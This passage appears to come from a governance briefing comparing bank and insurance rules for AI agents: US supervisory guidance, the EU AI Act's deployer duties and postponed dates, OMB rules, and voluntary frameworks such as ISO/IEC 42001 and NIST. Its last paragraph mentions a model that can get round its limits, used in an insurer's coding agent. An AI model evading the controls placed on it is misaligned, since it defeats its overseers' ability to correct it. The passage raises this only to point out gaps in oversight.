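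### Does leaving agents out create a gap?

Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and limits on acceptable performance. Agents often work in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input and mistakes spread, and the American Banker article on unanswered questions argues that the new guidance doesn't establish who is accountable for the result. A good test, which the article proposes, is whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in its critical work without making a phone call first. Banks may also have less protection against losses than they assume. Since January 2026, standard clauses have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and the article says that AI suppliers limit their liability by contract to twelve months of fees.

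The gap could soon matter more. In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC said that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). SR 11-7 was meant to protect decisions of this kind.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion. It argues that no fixed framework could keep pace with models that suppliers update continuously and employees use in unforeseen ways, and that validating such a model before deployment is "nearly impossible". It adds that strict rules could also do harm, because a bank is more exposed to attackers if a validation process designed for models of credit losses stops it from using AI to defend itself, while the attackers have no such process. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's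 vice chair for supervision, made a similar case in a speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published on 1 May. She said that novel technologies may need a different approach, and that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents.

This is a strong argument against detailed rules on testing, since a regulator that had prescribed particular tests for language models in 2024 would have had to rewrite them by now. It is a weak argument against requiring each agent to have an owner, an inventory entry and a way to stop it, because none of these depends on how the model works. American banks used much the same principles for 15 years, and the British principles have no exclusion. "Nearly impossible" is also too strong, because the insurer can keep Model A on a fixed version and test it before it pays anyone, even if the tests miss rare failures.

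The OCC's November framework supplies much of the missing advice but sets no consequences for ignoring it. A bank that names no owner for an agent breaks no stated standard, and supervisors may have no clear grounds to act until the agent's failures amount to an unsafe practice. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct the oversight of AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners already have tools to keep these systems safe. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general disagree with the federal agencies' approach and want Congress to move in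 the opposite direction.

### What the law requires of other organisations

The EU's AI Act binds any organisation that uses AI in the EU, but its heaviest duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. A deployer of one must:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months;
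- suspend it and notify the supplier and the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk;
- tell employees before using it at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

Public bodies must also assess how an AI system will affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The same applies to companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Deployers that break their duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

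These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices.

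The insurer's three deployments are probably not high-risk, because the Act's list includes life and health insurance but not home and motor. However, if the personnel department used the drafting assistant to rank job applicants, that use would be high-risk, even with no change to the software. The insurer might also count as the system's provider, with much heavier duties, because it had changed the system's purpose.

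Other EU laws already apply to the claims agent. Data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so the rule that the agent may not refuse cover is prudent and also helps the insurer comply. The same law requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and a review when the risk changes. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and most insurers since January 2025, requires a register of contracts with technology suppliers and an exit plan for those that support critical work. An insurer that waited for the AI Act before reviewing its agents could already be breaking these laws.

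In the United States, OMB's rules bind federal agencies but not companies. For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and give the people it affects a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements and has no waiver must stop using the system.

### Guidance and voluntary standards

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published by IMDA, is voluntary. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users use agents responsibly. As with the guidance from the six cyber security agencies, an organisation can't be fined just for ignoring it, but may find its conduct harder to defend after an accident.

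ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the roles, policies, assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. Certification is evidence of a working process, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is safe. For example, the insurer could be certified and still have set the wrong payment cap.

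NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has no official certificate and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In February 2026, the US Treasury published a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, one of the first two of six planned resources for banks, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026). A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract, for example if a large customer requires its insurer to have an ISO certificate.

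| Rule or standard | Status | What determines how strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployers' duties | Law | The use, such as recruitment or credit scoring |
| OMB's rules on high-impact AI | Binding on US federal agencies | Whether AI is the principal basis for a significant decision |
| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Guidance, without generative AI or agents | What the bank uses the model for and how much depends on it, as well as the model's complexity |
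| OCC's examiner framework | Advice to examiners | Consequences, autonomy and human oversight |
| PRA's principles | Supervisor's expectations | The model's importance to the bank and its complexity |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | The agent's task, access and powers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Criteria that the organisation sets for its own uses |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary, without certification | The same |

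Under most of these rules, whether a review is required depends mainly on how the model is used. Only the two sets of bank guidance give much weight to the model's complexity, and neither uses a developer's safety classification. The EU does classify some models as posing systemic risk, but the resulting duties fall on the developer.

Classifying by use is sensible for most harms, but it doesn't account for whether a model can get round its limits. If the insurer replaced Model A with Astra in its coding agent, the AI Act would not require a new review. Data protection law might, if the change put customers' files at greater risk. The OCC's framework suggests that banks reassess a use after any material change, but it doesn't apply to a European insurer. The insurer therefore has to require such reassessments in its own policy and give someone other than the head of claims the power to enforce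 them.
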